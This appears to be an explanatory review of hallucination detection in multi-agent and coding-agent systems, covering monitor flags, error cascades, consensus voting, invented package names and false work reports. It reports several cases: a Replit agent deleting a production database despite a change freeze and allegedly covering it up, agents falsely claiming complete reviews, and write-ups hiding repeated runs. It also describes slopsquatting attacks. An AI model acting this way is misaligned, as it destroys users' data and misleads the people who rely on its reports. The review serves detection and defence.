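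The entailment model had the best AUROC, 0.689, against 0.613 for BERT and 0.599 for Longformer. Longformer's longer context evidently didn't guarantee a better result. Longformer was expected to do best on procedural and scope errors, but the paper reports only one overall score per classifier, so that prediction is untested. The dataset of 225 trajectories is also very small for training a model to read long records.

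The classifiers' F1 scores should not be compared with the judge's. Flagging trajectories at random would give a precision of about 68%, yet the entailment model's precision was 50% and Longformer's was 47%. This may be because their test data contained a smaller share of hallucinations than the full dataset, or because their scores refer to single steps rather than whole trajectories.

### The execution-quality flags

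According to the paper, simple flags from AssetOpsBench predict hallucination better than any of the trained classifiers. Each flag records whether a run as a whole met a criterion. The table shows how often reviewers found a hallucination in runs that met each criterion and in runs that did not.

| Criterion | Hallucinated if met | Hallucinated if not met | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and justification | 9.1% | 94.3% | 0.908 |
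| Result verification | 6.4% | 91.0% | 0.863 |
| Task completion | 2.3% | 90.0% | 0.853 |
| Data retrieval accuracy | 43.0% | 89.6% | 0.771 |
| Correct sequence of agents | 43.7% | 86.6% | 0.738 |

According to the method section, AssetOpsBench produces these flags at the end of the trajectory. However, the abstract describes them as "available during the agent loop", and the conclusion recommends building runtime monitors from them. If the flags were available during a run, a plant could stop the run as soon as its justification became unclear.

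The prompt that Patel and colleagues published with AssetOpsBench supports the method section. After a run ends, a program sends an LLM judge the question, the expected answer, the agent's thinking and its final response. The judge returns all five flags in a single reply, plus a sixth for whether the agent hallucinated. The flags are therefore the judgments of another LLM judge that is also given the expected answer. They can't be used as warnings during the run, because the judge needs the final response to set them.

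#### Overlap with the hallucination label

The criteria also overlap with Trajel's definition of hallucination, which depends on consistency with the evidence and the task. A response passes on clarity and justification only if it gives adequate explanations or evidence for its claims and the agent's reasoning does not contradict the expected behaviour. The chiller answer fails both tests because nothing supports it. An AUROC of 0.908 shows mainly that a language model and a person tend to agree about whether a run's claims have support.

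Hallucinations also coincided closely with task failure in this dataset, although the reviewers' rules did not count failure alone as hallucination. Based on the percentages, only 43 of the 213 runs with complete flags finished their task, and one of those 43 contained a hallucination. Of the 170 runs that didn't finish, 153 contained one. A detector could therefore score well by recognising failed runs, without identifying any false statements.

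Such a low completion rate may be unusual. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports a rate of about 65% for GPT-4.1, the best model on the AssetOpsBench leaderboard. Trajel may have used weaker models or harder tasks. Hallucination and failure might overlap less in a system that usually succeeds.

The comparison with the trained classifiers is also unequal, because the classifiers had only the trajectory. A fairer comparison is with the judge that labelled hallucinations directly, which also had the expected answer. Puzzlingly, the clarity flag matched the reviewers' hallucination label in 199 of 213 runs (93%), while this judge matched it in only 79%.

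It is also higher than the agreement between AssetOpsBench's judge and human experts on the flags. Patel and colleagues found that the judge matched the experts 75% of the time across all six criteria on 40 tasks, with a kappa of 0.55. One would not expect a flag to predict a related label much better than the judge and experts agree on the flag itself. If the reviewers' files included the flags as well as the judge's verdict, that might explain the difference.

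Missing data add a little more uncertainty, because twelve trajectories lacked at least one flag. The counts imply that reviewers had labelled all twelve as sound. The clarity flag's AUROC would lie between 0.84 and 0.92, depending on what the flag would have been for these trajectories.

#### From a flag to a kill switch

When a run failed on both clarity and result verification, reviewers found a hallucination 97.1% of the time. Badave and colleagues suggest this combination could serve as a kill switch for the coordinating agent, once it has been tested further on new work. The 97.1% depends on how common hallucinations are, and they occurred in 72% of the runs with complete flags.

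If a plant's agents hallucinated in only 5% of 1,000 runs and the clarity flag worked as well as it did in Trajel, the flag would catch about 48 of the 50 hallucinated runs. It would also stop about 145 sound runs, so about three out of four alarms would be false.

A monitor running alongside the agent would not have the expected answer. After each step, it could ask a language model whether the observations so far support what the agent has just said. HaluCheck tested this kind of evidence check, and its best judge assessed 72% of English trajectories correctly. Badave and colleagues did not test a clarity check that works this way, so their results don't show how well one would perform.

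### How far the results carry

All of Trajel's trajectories come from one simulated industrial setting and one framework for coordinating agents. AssetOpsBench's own results suggest that the framework matters a great deal. Its judge found hallucinations in 11% of Llama 4 Maverick's runs when the coordinator called agents one at a time, and in 47% when it planned everything in advance. When Patel and colleagues removed the worked examples from the agents' prompts, the number of GPT-4.1 runs with hallucinations rose from 2 to 35 out of 65. These rates aren't comparable with Trajel's, because the AssetOpsBench judge mainly checks whether agents invent a response or claim success without doing the work.

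Performance may not even carry over between sets of industrial tasks. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) examined a competition in which teams improved agents that all ran on the same model. The agents faced 11 public tasks and 11 hidden ones about unfamiliar kinds of equipment. Among 13 teams that worked on how agents carry out a plan, the correlation between public and hidden scores was −0.13, though with so few teams the true correlation could still be moderately positive. Among 20 teams that worked on planning, the correlation was 0.69.

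At least one of Trajel's failure patterns also appears in Hugging Face's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, which covers 310 trajectories of agents that handle faults in computer systems. The strongest predictor of failure was incorrect verification, with agents often declaring success before checking that they had solved the problem.

Trajel also assumes that its tools return accurate data. A tool can return an empty result, as with the chiller, but the study does not cover drifted sensors that report the wrong temperature, which occur in real plants.

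Badave and colleagues did not test two of the three main families of detector, probes and semantic entropy. They left semantic entropy to future work, saying it requires access to a model's internals. But its discrete version needs only the text of repeated answers, so they could have tested it on any of the six models whose agents they could run again.

The chiller run would be a good place to start. Its tools only read and analyse stored sensor data, so a researcher could safely repeat the whole task as well as its last step. Semantic entropy would detect the false report only if the summarising agent sometimes wrote that the result was missing.

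## Chains of agents: what happens to a false claim as it is passed on

In the chiller run, the agent that made the false claim also wrote the final answer, so no later agent could correct it. A false claim made earlier passes through other agents, which may repeat it, act on it or correct it. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), states the usual expectation that one invented fact can spread through later rounds and set off further failures. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes such cascades to agents treating each other's output as a premise, to repetition, and to agents storing and reusing unchecked claims. The first of these was enough at the hotel, where the planner took the payments agent's message as a premise.

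### A chain that lowered the hallucination score

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) measured hallucination in 500 chains of agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Half of the chains had two agents and half had three. The first agent answered a prompt from memory. Each later agent received the prompt and all the earlier answers, and wrote a new answer. A program then split each of the 1,250 answers into claims and gave the answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1.

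If *h*<sub>1</sub> is the first agent's score and *h*<sub>L</sub> the last agent's, the amplification factor is

*A* = *h*<sub>L</sub> / *h*<sub>1</sub>.

A factor above 1 means that the score rose along the chain, and a factor below 1 means that it fell.

| | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score, first agent | 0.413 | 0.422 |
| Hallucination score, last agent | 0.345 | 0.272 |
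| Amplification factor | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Factual accuracy, first agent | 0.795 | 0.789 |
| Factual accuracy, last agent | 0.790 | 0.769 |

The score fell, and it fell further in the longer chains, but factual accuracy fell too. The two numbers therefore can't be the shares of false and true claims in an answer, because those shares add up to 1 and can't both fall.

Suppose instead that accuracy depends on how many facts from a reference list the answer contains. The first answer contains eight of the ten facts on the list, plus four false claims. A second agent deletes three of the false claims and one of the true ones. Accuracy falls because the answer now contains seven of the facts instead of eight, even though the share of false claims drops from 4 in 12 to 1 in 8. The paper defines factual accuracy only as agreement between the claims and the reference facts, so its calculation may differ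 from this one.

The researchers also matched claims between consecutive answers, and what they found fits this explanation.

| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| False claim corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| False claim weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| False claim kept | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| False claim amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Claim deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
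| True claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Claim changed in some other way | 2.1% | 1.3% |

About half of the claims in the table were false claims that the next agent corrected or softened. Deleting claims also lowers the hallucination score, but it can remove useful detail. The table omits true claims that stayed true, so it doesn't show what share of all true claims the agents made false.

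#### Position or model

In the main experiment, the models seem to have always run in the same order, with GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. GPT-5.3's average score is exactly the average for first agents, and LLaMA-3-70B's is exactly the score of third agents. The fall in the score could mean that later agents correct earlier ones, or just that LLaMA writes answers that score lower.

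A smaller table in the paper helps to separate the two explanations. It gives results for all six orders of the three models.

| Last model | Final hallucination scores | Final factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.263 and 0.271 | 0.772 and 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 | 0.776 and 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 | 0.789 and 0.791 |

When GPT-5.3 wrote first, its answers averaged 0.418 for hallucination and 0.792 for accuracy. When it wrote last, its hallucination score was about 0.09 lower and its accuracy was almost the same. Replacing it with LLaMA at the end of the chain lowered the hallucination score by another 0.065 and accounts for nearly all of the lost accuracy. So the trade-off between hallucination and accuracy that Jamshidi and colleagues attribute to repeated revision may come more from the choice of the last model. Even the first drop of 0.09 may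 not come from correcting errors, since GPT-5.3 could have copied sentences from the other two models, and the paper doesn't give their scores when they write alone.

#### What the score measures

The hallucination score has two parts. One compares each claim with a list of reference facts, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). The other comes from an LLM judge, which sorts each claim into categories such as "factually correct" and "fabricated fact". If *s* is the claim's similarity to the closest reference fact and *ψ* its resemblance to known patterns of hallucination, the first part is

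*r* = ((1 − *s*) + *λψ*) / (1 + *λ*),

where *λ* sets the weight of the patterns.

Similarity in meaning is a poor test of truth. "The Western Roman Empire fell in 476" and "The Western Roman Empire fell in 467" would have very similar embeddings. A true claim, meanwhile, counts as poorly supported if it is missing from the list. An agent could therefore lower its score by replacing unusual details with textbook statements, even if the details were correct.

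The scale doesn't start at zero either. The formula for *ψ* gives 0.5 to a claim that has nothing in common with any known pattern. With *λ* = 1, a claim identical to a reference fact would get *r* = 0.25, so a final score of 0.272 doesn't mean that 27% of the claims were false.

Jamshidi and colleagues tuned their scoring method on labelled examples but don't report how closely the final scores match human verdicts. In one test, they removed parts of the method one at a time, and the score for the same kind of chain rose from 0.272 to between 0.301 and 0.338. They take this as evidence that each part improves the system, but the agents never see the score, so changing the scoring method can't make their answers more or less true.

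The study's plan also includes chains of five and seven agents, and chains in which the researchers plant a false claim near the start, but the paper reports no results for either. The main experiment can't predict how the longer chains would score, because the score fell by 0.071 at the second agent and 0.079 at the third, with no sign of leveling off. Results for planted claims would have been more useful than results for longer chains, since they would show whether later agents can remove a particular error.

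### Why other teams repeat or add errors

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger amplification factors. The study compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, including web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft and software engineering. Teams and single agents had the same computing budget. The third column below is the team's average failure rate divided by the single agent's.

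| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent | "Trace-level" amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, outputs joined together | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

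The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text in the logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It doesn't mean that the team made 17 times as many false claims. The figure no longer helped to predict success once the researchers took account of other features of the teams. It can't be compared with the 0.64 from Jamshidi and colleagues.

In teams where a coordinator or other agents checked the work, the rate of factual errors was 22.7% lower than for a single agent (a factor of about 0.77). In teams of separate agents, it was 4.6% higher (a factor of 1.05). The two studies agree more closely on this measure than on their headline numbers, since both find fewer errors when one agent reviews another's work.

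Success depended heavily on the task. The share of financial analyses completed rose from 34.9% to 63.1% when agents worked under a coordinator, because they could study filings, news and operations in parallel. In Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Crafting an object takes a few steps in a fixed order, and the teams used their budget on messages about a recipe that one agent could have looked up immediately.

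Debate can also turn disagreement into a shared error. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) had agents discuss multiple-choice exam questions. On questions where they first disagreed, the agents all agreed on a wrong answer 14.2% of the time after one round and 23.9% after three. The share was 34.8% in law and 12.1% in mathematics, where an agent can rework a calculation instead of relying on another's word. These figures don't show that debate made the answers worse overall, since other disagreements may have ended with all agents choosing the right answer.

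More contact between agents doesn't necessarily correct false claims. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) studied groups of small open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, discussing whether a factual claim was true. Which models could talk to each other had little effect on the group's conclusion, and some models settled confidently on false claims. Kim and colleagues found larger differences between teams, but their teams also differed in whether any agent was assigned to check.

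Access to evidence probably matters most. The agents in *Hallucination Cascade* wrote about well-known subjects, so the second model could detect an error about photosynthesis from its training. When the researchers instead gave a single model retrieved documents, its hallucination score fell and its factual accuracy rose. The main chains didn't achieve both improvements.

The hotel's planner was in a much weaker position. It saw only the payments agent's summary and couldn't work out from general knowledge whether the bank data for 30 April had loaded. Its job was to act on the summary, and nobody had asked it to revise anything. Adding a third or fourth agent with the same summary would only have put more steps between the warning and the cancellation.

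### When agreement is evidence

Many systems ask several agents the same question and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right. This works if their errors are independent. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 20% of the time. A majority is wrong if exactly two agents are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104.

If three agents each misjudge a claim 20% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as one agent. If all three always make the same errors, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, so the second and third agents don't improve accuracy.

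Real agents fall in between. In the middle column below, all three agents are wrong together on 10% of questions. On the rest, they make independent errors, which bring each agent's overall error rate to 20%.

| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority wrong | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20.0% |
| All three agree | 52.0% | 73.3% | 100% |
| Answer wrong when all three agree | 1.5% | 13.8% | 20.0% |

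When agents share half of their errors, the majority is only slightly less accurate, but their agreement becomes a much weaker check for errors. A unanimous answer is wrong nine times as often as it would be if the errors were independent. Adding more agents can't bring the majority's error rate below 10%, the rate of the errors they share.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two ways agents can reach a false consensus. They may run on the same or similar models and make the same mistake separately, or they may start with different answers and conform to the apparent majority. It cites an evaluation of more than 350 models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. That figure covers only the questions both models got wrong, so a second model can still help, as Tan and colleagues found.

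In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested how much voting helps when nothing outside the models can check the answer. They took 25 answers from each of five open models of 4 to 235 billion parameters and combined all 125 using five rules. Some rules counted votes, and others gave more weight to confident answers or to answers that were more popular than the models had predicted. No rule consistently beat a single answer across questions of fact, common sense, expert knowledge and forecasting.

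On yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, accuracy was 5.7%, while guessing would give 50%. The figure is this low partly because the exam's makers had kept questions that earlier models got wrong, but it is still a clear case of models agreeing on falsehoods.

The models' shared knowledge doesn't account for all the agreement. The researchers also showed the models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models made the same choice more often than they would by chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35.

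*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took 12 solutions to each problem from one strong model and chose among them by their agreement with other models' answers. On seven benchmarks, this method was 0.5 to 20 percentage points more accurate than a vote among one model's own samples, though errors common to all the models still limited its accuracy.

The form of the question may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Two agents that both get a yes-or-no question wrong are bound to agree. When the answer could be any number, two independent mistakes will rarely match, so agreement is stronger evidence that the answer is right. Many decisions that developers give to teams of agents, such as whether to cancel a booking, are yes-or-no questions.

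### Bounding the errors that a team accepts

*Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) proposes a two-part method that aims to limit the errors resulting from false consensus.

The first is a penalty called Score Deviation, which lowers the team's confidence as its members' factual assessments diverge. Suppose three agents score one claim at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another at 0.7 each, so that both average 0.7. If the penalty were the standard deviation, the first claim's score would drop to 0.42 and the second's would stay at 0.7.

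The second part sets the minimum score a claim needs to be accepted. It uses Learn-Then-Test, a general statistical procedure that requires a set of claims with known answers. The procedure tests each possible threshold and keeps it only if the data rule out too high a false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted claims that are wrong.

With the false discovery rate limited to 2%, the method had a recall of 71.7%, compared with 47.4% for simpler scores. If recall means the share of true claims that the system accepts, the method would accept 717 of 1,000 true claims, along with at most about 15 false ones. The other 283 true claims would need another check. Under the same limit, the simpler scores would leave 526 true claims to check, 243 more than the method.

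The guarantee holds only if the labelled claims are a fair sample of those the system will process, so a developer who adds a new kind of task or changes the models has to calibrate again. The limit also applies only on average, so the claims accepted on one difficult subject could be wrong far more than 2% of the time. A strict limit requires a lot of data. Even if every accepted claim in the sample were right, it would take 149 of them to rule out an error rate above 2% with 95% confidence.

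The penalty also cannot detect an error that all the agents share, because they don't disagree about it. Calibration gives some protection, since shared errors in the labelled sample count against every threshold that lets them through. In the middle column of the table above, 13.8% of unanimous answers are wrong, so a system that relied on agreement alone could not meet a 2% error limit at any threshold, and the procedure would correctly accept no answers. With independent errors, only 1.5% of unanimous answers are wrong, so they could be accepted.

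*From Debate to Decision* applies a related technique, conformal prediction, to the debates described earlier. The method keeps every answer that calibration can't rule out and sends the question to a person if more than one is left. With a target of keeping the right answer 95% of the time, it flagged 81.9% of the cases in which the agents had agreed on a wrong answer. That figure doesn't measure how many correct agreements a person would also have to review.

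### GUARDIAN: looking for the odd one out

The detectors in earlier sections examine answers, steps or whole records. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) presents a detector for the messages agents exchange over several rounds of discussion.

1. The program draws a graph in which each agent in each round is a point. An arrow runs from an agent to every agent that reads its message in the next round. BERT turns the text of each message into a list of numbers.
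2. A neural network compresses the graph of the discussion so far, then tries to reconstruct the latest messages and connections from the compressed version.
3. Each agent gets an anomaly score, which is higher the worse the reconstruction fits its message and connections.
4. The program removes the agent with the highest score, and the others continue.

The network needs no labelled hallucinations because it learns from earlier rounds what a normal exchange looks like. It also works with closed models.

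In one example, four agents disagreed about a mathematics problem. GUARDIAN removed an agent the researchers had given malicious instructions, and in the next round it removed one that had hallucinated. The remaining two agreed on the right answer.

The main tests used four agents and 100 questions from each of several collections. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with GPT-4o when nobody interfered with the agents. DyLAN, another framework for teams of agents, has no special defence.

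| | General knowledge | Mathematics | Fact checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | 80.1 | 52.3 | 33.3 |
| DyLAN | 83.3 | 76.4 | 37.4 |
| GUARDIAN, latest round only | 86.4 | 76.6 | 40.4 |
| GUARDIAN, all rounds | 84.9 | 78.5 | 41.8 |

GUARDIAN and DyLAN both did far better than plain debate in mathematics. The full version of GUARDIAN led DyLAN by 1.6 to 4.4 points, which is a small margin on 100 questions, even with each test run three times. When the researchers planted errors in agents or messages, GUARDIAN's detection rate averaged above 80%. It also needed the fewest model calls of the methods compared, because the agents it removes make no more calls.

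Using earlier rounds didn't always help. With GPT-3.5 on mathematics, accuracy fell from 55.1% with three agents to 45.5% with seven in the full version, but rose from 50.2% to 53.2% in the version that used only the latest round. All the models tested are now old, and seven agents is a small team by current standards.

A more basic limitation is that an unusual message can be true. If three of four agents share a misconception, the correct agent will stand out, and removing it leaves a unanimous wrong answer. This is a risk in the fact-checking test, where GPT-4o's teams were wrong more than half the time. GUARDIAN is better suited to an isolated error or a single compromised agent than to errors the agents share.

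Zhou and colleagues also gave all their agents the same role, so they all answered the same question in each round and the program could compare their messages. The hotel's agents have different jobs. Only the payments agent reported on the bank data, so an odd-one-out test has no other report to compare with its message, which looked routine. The developer could instead make the payments agent attach the raw search result to its summary, so that the planner would receive the warning about 30 April along with the claim that the data were complete.

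## Coding agents: invented packages and false reports of finished work

Coding agents leave unusually good evidence for checking their claims. A program can look up a package, compile the code, rerun the tests and read the log of the agent's actions. It can often check a claim directly instead of estimating how likely it is to be true from the model's uncertainty or other agents' opinions.

### Invented package names

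Programmers build on packages, which are code published by other people. Most Python packages come from a public registry called PyPI, and most JavaScript packages from one called npm. A language model that writes code also names the packages the code needs, and sometimes it invents one. For example, if the hotel's developer asks for a program that reads the bank's payment files, the model might recommend installing "hotel-bankfeed", which nobody has published. This is a factual hallucination, and a single query to PyPI would show that the package doesn't exist.

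In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Half of the prompts were popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of widely used packages. The researchers took package names from the install commands in the answers and asked each model which packages its code or the task required. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the package registries' January 2024 lists.

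Of the 2.23 million package names, 19.7% were invented. The average rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. All these models are now very old.

Using four of the models, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each ten more times. The same name appeared all ten times in 43% of cases and never reappeared in 39%. Semantic entropy would not flag the names that appeared every time.

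Models can judge fairly well whether a package is real, but looking it up is much more reliable. GPT-4 Turbo judged package names from its own code with a precision and recall of 0.89. If this means it caught 89% of invented names and wrongly flagged 11% of real ones, about three-quarters of its flags would be false alarms at its actual invention rate of 3.59%.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned, about the same as the best models from 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, was no longer an outlier. Small models still do far worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026),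 eight models, some with under 2 billion parameters, invented 24.7% of their Python packages on average, and 11.5% when given retrieved information.

Looking up package names can wrongly count real packages as invented. Churilov first used lists from 2025, then repeated the check against the live registries, and every model's rate of invented packages fell by about a fifth. Some of the packages had appeared after the lists were made. Others came from correct import statements, because a Python package can have one name in the registry and another in code. PyYAML, for example, is imported as "yaml".

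The models in these studies could not test their own suggestions. An agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error message and can look for another. An invented name will therefore usually add a step or two to the agent's work, but it is more dangerous if the installation succeeds.

### When somebody registers the name

An attacker can put many programming questions to popular models, collect the package names they invent and publish malicious packages under those names. Neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. A developer or agent that follows the model's suggestion then installs the attacker's code, which can start running during installation. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this attack "slopsquatting", according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). Names that recur are the most useful to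 an attacker, and Churilov found 104 that all five models had invented. Checking one model's suggestion against another's would not expose those names.

Once the attacker has registered "hotel-bankfeed", looking up the name no longer reveals that the model invented it, because the package now exists. Installing the package to test it would be worse, since installation is how the attack succeeds.

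So far this seems to be rare. Of the 2,282 names that the five models invented in April 2026, 25 were in the registries by early November, so looking names up there would still have caught about 99% of them. Churilov did not inspect most of the 25 packages, but one had carried malware. Researchers and defenders also reserve such names, so a registration isn't proof of an attack. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

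Checking whether a package's name exists isn't enough to catch a malicious package. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts a package as hallucinated if somebody first registered it after the model's knowledge cutoff, because the model can't have learned about it in training. This rule would flag a "hotel-bankfeed" that appeared last month, but it would also flag every genuine new package, including one whose documentation an agent has just read.

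*Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a coding agent that checks each package name with a classifier trained on package metadata. If a name looks invented, the agent queries the model again at a higher temperature, up to 1.2. This may stop the model from repeating the same name, but Spracklen and colleagues found that models invent more packages at higher temperatures, with a sharp increase for OpenAI's models at temperatures above 1. A list of approved packages is safer, though someone has to maintain it.

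### The Replit incident

A missing package is easy to detect by checking the registry. In July 2025, a coding agent took a harmful action and then made statements that were harder to check at the time. The action did more damage than any of the statements.

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit and had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable".

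Most accounts of the agent's false statements come from Lemkin. According to SFist (2025), he said the agent had fabricated reports and user data to cover up the deletion. It also told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's documentation, a rollback would also reverse database changes.

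When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked after its queries came back empty. An empty result also preceded the false report in the chiller run. Still, the agent's explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its motives whether or not that account is true.

The deletion and the false statements call for different safeguards. A detector that looks for false statements can't catch a command to delete a database, because a command is neither true nor false. The command did conflict with the user's instructions, which makes it a faithfulness hallucination in the broad sense. An LLM judge that checked each command against the instructions before it ran might have stopped it. But even the best judges in HaluCheck made many mistakes, whereas an agent without permission to write to the production database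 can't delete it. Masad's remedies mostly limited what the agent could do. Replit began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat.

The claim about the rollback was a better target for a detector. The harm would have come from Lemkin believing it and giving up on his data, so there was still time to catch it. Checking Replit's documentation would have shown that it contradicted the claim, and restoring a backup to a separate copy would have shown whether the claim was true. A program could have caught the fabricated user data by comparing the records with a backup or checking the log to see what had created them.

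### How often agents misreport their work

In most false reports, an agent says it has finished when it hasn't, or that a fix works when it has only edited the file. Developers who hand over long tasks often rely on the agent's reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined 5,851 real coding sessions in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* and found that the agents' reports mentioned only about one action in eleven.

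Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' reports with their logs in a controlled test. They asked agents running on 12 models to review collections of files, such as a company's billing code or a set of mathematical proofs. Every collection was small enough to fit in the model's context. A program counted a file as touched if a tool result in the log contained at least one line unique to that file. An LLM judge then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files.

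Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). The judge sorted those runs as follows.

| What the report said about the gap | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted that the review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |

Agents that made false claims missed deliberately planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file. When a review was incomplete, Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or made a false claim, while Grok-4.6 usually said nothing about it.

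A detector that checks only the statements in a report would miss the reports in the second row of the table, which are about a third of the misleading ones. To catch those, a program has to list what the task required the agent to do and look for each item in the log.

Other tests found fewer problems. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), agents got a one-line instruction and the code for a small project in which a shortcut would look like a finished job. In 12 attempts, most of the 14 combinations of model and software never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, and the worst two did so twice. The tasks were much shorter than a review of many files, which may explain the difference.

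### Checking a report against the log

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied 435 reports from a public collection of everyday coding sessions. (They are a different group from the Yang and colleagues who altered tool results.) They compared every claim with the session log up to when the report was written, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%). The developers had agreed to publish their sessions, so the rate may be different inside companies.

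In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. The others misreported an observation, credited evidence to the wrong thing or gave a faulty technical explanation. Many of the reports described real work. One agent merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to a different place from the one the user had specified. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was for the older version, which was still running.

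Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and compare each one with the log. The kinds of error they had found guide its checks. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same log and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The counts below were calculated from the paper's percentages and cover 409 reports containing 2,356 claims, 484 of them unfaithful.

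| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| False alarms | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

FaithDetector raised about one false alarm for every ten reports, few enough for a developer to investigate each one. It did far better than the judges in HaluCheck or Trajel, probably in part because it used a stronger model and in part because claims about an agent's own actions are easy to check against a log. Some of the advantage may not carry over to other data, because the same team defined the kinds of error, labelled the reports and designed the detector. The team acknowledges that the labels and the detector may share mistakes. The baseline's prompt was also very open-ended, so the baseline may have listed only the most obvious problems.

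A check like this runs after the agent has finished, which would have been too late to save Lemkin's database. It is early enough to catch a false report of finished work if it runs before the developer accepts the work or another agent builds on it.

### Write-ups that mislead without a false sentence

The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could do a complete piece of AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU hours to invent a new training method. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

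The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets chance produce a good score. If a useless method's scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points. Fable 5 noted during its work that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both models also described their methods at length and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

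Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so a detector that compared each sentence with the log could have passed them. Running a program would still have helped. It could count the training runs in the log and compare the number with the write-up, or retrain the method several times and report the average score instead of the best. Judging whether a method is new is harder because it requires knowledge of earlier research.

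### What running the code can settle

The table lists common claims in an agent's report, with a direct check for each and a question that the check leaves open.

| Claim | Direct check | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| The package exists | Look it up in the registry | Whether it is safe |
| The code compiles | Compile it | Whether it does the right thing |
| The tests pass | Rerun them on the delivered files | Whether they test what the user wanted |
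| The agent changed a file | Compare the old and new versions | Whether the change is right |
| The fix is live | Compare the running version with the new one | Whether the fix works |
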